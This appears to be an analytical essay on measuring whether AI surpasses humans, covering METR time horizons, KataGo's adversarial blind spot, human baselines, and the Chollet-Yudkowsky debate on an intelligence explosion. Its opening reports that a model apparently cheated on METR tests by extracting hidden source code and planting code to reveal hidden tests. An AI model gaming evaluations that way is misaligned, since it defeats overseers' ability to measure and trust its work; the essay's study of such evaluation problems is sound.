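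GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on these tests than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) published three estimates.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
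| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares these figures with those of Anthropic's models. Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos if cheating counts as failure, but far ahead of Opus if it counts as success.

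A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done as well on those four tasks as on the six it attempted honestly, but it may have cheated because it was stuck. In METR's case, discarding also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

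METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is right for someone who wants working software. A security expert might care more about the third figure, since finding a hidden test suite takes skill and could be dangerous elsewhere, but that figure would still be a poor measure of how well Sol writes programs. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared.

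### How often, and for how long

A 50% success rate is a strange standard for most jobs, and METR also reports time horizons at 80%. On its original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore more than twice as long as GPT-5's at 50% but only 8% longer at 80%.

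The ranking of two models can even reverse when the required success rate changes. The same notes give xAI's Grok 4 a 50% horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes. But at 80%, they list o3 and Claude 4 Opus as the joint leaders before GPT-5, with 20 minutes each, so Grok 4 must have been behind o3.

Opus 4.5's odds of success fall from 4:1 on tasks that take a person 27 minutes to 1:1 on tasks that take 289 minutes, a difference of about 3.4 doublings in length. If each doubling divides the odds by the same number, that number is about 1.5. At that rate, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That is far outside the range the two figures cover, so seven seconds is not a reliable estimate. Still, a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work in which one failure in a hundred is too many. People fail too, and a fair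 comparison would need their success rate on the same tasks.

The time limit can reverse the result of a comparison between AI and people. In 2024, METR's RE-Bench gave seven machine learning research tasks to AI agents and 61 human experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents found quick improvements and then made little use of additional time. These results are now out of date as a measure of AI, but reporting only the two-hour scores would have been misleading.

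### A champion with a blind spot

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, even though human amateurs could beat it. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

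KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. Head-to-head wins therefore do not give an overall ranking of the three.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: a version of KataGo already trained on positions from the attack, one they trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and one they built with a different kind of neural network. Newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against these systems, respectively, mostly with variations on the same attack.

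KataGo is superhuman if judged by its average result against ordinary opponents, but worse than a competent amateur if judged by its worst result, because the amateur would see that the ring of stones was in danger. The average result suits someone who wants advice on a normal game, while someone who would lose a lot if an unknown opponent beat KataGo should consider the worst result. People may also have blind spots that nobody has found, because no attacker can play millions of games against one person who never learns from losing.

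*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that errors at seemingly easy tasks don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excellence at one kind of task doesn't show that it has broad abilities. KataGo's losses fit both claims. It is still skilled at Go despite them, but that skill didn't guarantee that it could detect a threat obvious to a beginner.

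### More code but few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The size of the gain therefore depends on whether one measures code or finished products. Both figures describe people working with AI rather than AI on its own.

Part of the difference could come from work that AI speeds up less. Suppose a release takes ten days, four for writing code and six for deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If people write code 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 1.4 days and the release takes 7.4, so the team can publish about 35% more releases. Code could also become less useful as it becomes easier to write. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found no corresponding rise in downloads, which is a reason not to treat even releases as the final measure of success.

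### Who the humans are

Comparisons between AI systems and people depend on how well researchers measured the people. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support many claims of superhuman performance. If a model beats ten tired volunteers who were paid a few pence each, we learn little about how it compares with people who try hard.

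*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries (2025)* shows how much a human baseline can depend on a researcher's decision. 517 paid participants took its test online, with 20 attempts at each problem. Scores varied widely, and the researchers thought this often reflected effort rather than ability. They therefore used the 80th percentile of the 20 scores on each problem as "human" performance, aiming to represent an average person who was paying attention.

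Suppose that on every problem, five of 20 people get full marks and the rest get nothing. The mean score is 25%, but the 80th percentile is 100%. A model that scores 60% is well above people if the standard is the mean, and well below them if it is the 80th percentile. If different people solve different problems, using the 80th percentile on every problem sets a standard higher than nearly every participant's overall score. It makes sense to correct for people who weren't trying, but a separate test of effort would be a more direct way to decide whom to leave out.

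*STREAM (ChemBio) (2025)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to say how many people took part, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. Developers must also explain their choice if they summarise human results by something other than the mean or the measure they used for the model. These details would let readers notice a bad baseline, though they wouldn't improve it. Burnell and colleagues ask for equal conditions, including the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools.

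Choosing which human population to compare against is harder. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales (2026)* calls the whole world population an ideal reference but points out that it includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. AI may therefore reach that "human level" more easily than the level of healthy, educated adults. A world average could also hide what people know in small countries or minority groups.

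For the longest tasks, there may be no human measurements. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that METR estimates how long people take on long tasks more often than it measures it. Partly for this reason, she doesn't take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally, and its confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Comparing models with people becomes more expensive as the models improve.

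### Chollet and Yudkowsky on an intelligence explosion

Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In a 2017 essay, François Chollet argued that this can't happen because intelligence depends on its situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

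Chollet argued from the no-free-lunch theorem that general intelligence doesn't exist. Humans and octopuses are each good at being what they are. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human abilities. He concluded that improving the brain alone can't make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, because its body, surroundings and culture would have to improve too. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. In a later interview, transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he said that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence.

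Yudkowsky replied that the theorem matters little in a world with patterns, such as ours, where some ways of learning can find more patterns than others. He compared two rules for predicting the tosses of a coin, one that always gives heads a probability of 73% and Laplace's rule of succession, which learns from the tosses so far:

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

We can score the two rules by adding up a loss of log₂(1/*p*) for each event that occurs, where *p* is the probability the rule gave that event. A lower total is better.

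| Result of 200 tosses | Loss of the 73% rule | Loss of Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 146 heads (73%) | 168 | 172 |
| 14 heads (7%) | 358 | 78 |

Neither rule wins on both coins. The 73% rule wins by about 4 points on the coin that suits it and loses by about 280 on the other. It comes out ahead overall only if the first coin has almost 99% of the weight, so someone would have to be very confident of facing that coin to prefer it. It can therefore make sense to call one way of learning more general than another even if no learner wins everywhere.

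Yudkowsky replied similarly about the octopus, arguing that every learner needs some experience of a new situation but that Chollet had not shown it needs much. If an AI took three days to learn to control eight arms, its dependence on experience would hardly matter. People have learned to fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, though their ancestors did neither. He also asked why Chollet's argument doesn't rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees, which also depend on their bodies and surroundings.

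He replied to the point about high IQs that all humans have much the same brain. We can therefore learn little from the range of human ability about what a differently built mind could do. The Go program AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and overtook all human players after three days of playing against itself, which no person could have done. KataGo, which also learned largely by playing against itself, has overtaken everyone too, but it can still miss something that amateurs see. Go has exact rules, and a program can play millions of games cheaply, whereas experiments in biology or in training large AI models take much longer and cost much more.

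### Whether relativity rules out an explosion

Chollet was right that minds depend on their environments, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Good's argument requires a machine to be better than people at designing machines, in the places where people design them. It doesn't matter whether the machine could live at the bottom of the sea. If it also led on every task and criterion relevant to design work, it would dominate the human designers, and no choice of weights could rank them above it.

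Chalmers restated the argument without using the word "intelligence". Let G be some particular ability, such as programming, for which three things are true:

- People can build a system with more G than they have.
- Each increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G.
- A large enough increase in G brings an increase in some other ability we care about, such as doing science, which Chalmers calls H.

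If nothing prevents these systems from using their abilities, G will grow without a fixed limit and H will grow with it. The idea therefore doesn't need an "implicit definition of intelligence", because anyone can substitute a named ability. But Chalmers leaves open which abilities would grow with G. For example, a machine that improved its own programming might not become any better at making peace.

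The second condition is the most doubtful. If each generation is 10% better than the last at designing its successor, the 49th generation after the first is more than 100 times as good. If the improvements are instead 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and keep halving, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Both series begin with a machine that beats its designers, so even proof that an AI exceeds every human engineer would not show that an intelligence explosion follows.

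The scale is also partly a choice. Chalmers notes that an argument that works with one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail with a rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm. Claims about proportionate increases therefore need a scale with some practical meaning, such as the time or money a system needs to complete a design.

Chollet also made an argument that doesn't depend on intelligence being relative. He argued that when one part of a process improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times as fast but their computers didn't speed up, progress might be 50 times as fast. That implies that only about 2% of research time now goes to things that faster thinking can't shorten. If half of it went to waiting for experiments, progress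 would at most double, however fast the researchers thought. The two men disagree about this share, which researchers could measure.

In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result as progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research, which is some evidence against the claim that thinking was never a significant bottleneck. The result doesn't show how long the acceleration will last, and Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to Chollet's argument.

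Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in research. He points to internal data from OpenAI and Google, where the tasks are messier and the models' time horizons much shorter. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts predict. His figures and METR's don't contradict each other, because models can double the pace of research by helping with short tasks even if they can't complete long ones. Whether AI seems to exceed human researchers depends on which set of figures is used.

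### Evidence for a broad claim

Researchers can already support narrow claims of superiority well. For example, with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra solves most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median person who completes them. Other researchers can check this claim because it specifies the tasks, the human comparison group, the software and the criterion.

To show that a system exceeds humans broadly, researchers would have to fix a list of tasks before knowing how the system does on them. They could invite sceptics to add to the list and include some tasks that nobody had written down when the system finished training. For a claim in Good's sense, the human competitors should be the best specialists in each field, with a good reason to try hard and the tools and time they normally have. If the claim is that a company no longer needs people, the human competitors should also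 be able to use AI, because the company's employees would.

Besides average scores, testers should report how often each side succeeds, what the worst results are, what the work costs, and whether the finished product is useful to the people who asked for it. To estimate the worst results, someone has to look for weaknesses as patiently as the researchers who attacked KataGo did. Testers also need the freedom to publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

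If the system leads on every task and every criterion, the result doesn't depend on how they are weighted. If it leads on most, the testers can report how much weight the others would need to reverse the result. Suppose the system is 10 points ahead on nine tasks and 40 points behind on the tenth. Humans lead overall only if the tenth task has more than 20% of the weight. Giving it that much weight might be reasonable if the task is noticing that a patient has stopped breathing, but not if it is choosing a font.

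No list of tasks can include everything, so testers could draw tasks at random from a large record of real work. If a system beat the best specialists on all 100 tasks in a sample, we could be about 95% confident that it would beat them on at least 97% of the tasks in the record. No sample could establish Good's "all", but this result would be good evidence for Bostrom's "virtually all" if the record covered the domains of interest. A record of paid work would leave out much of what people do for their friends and children.
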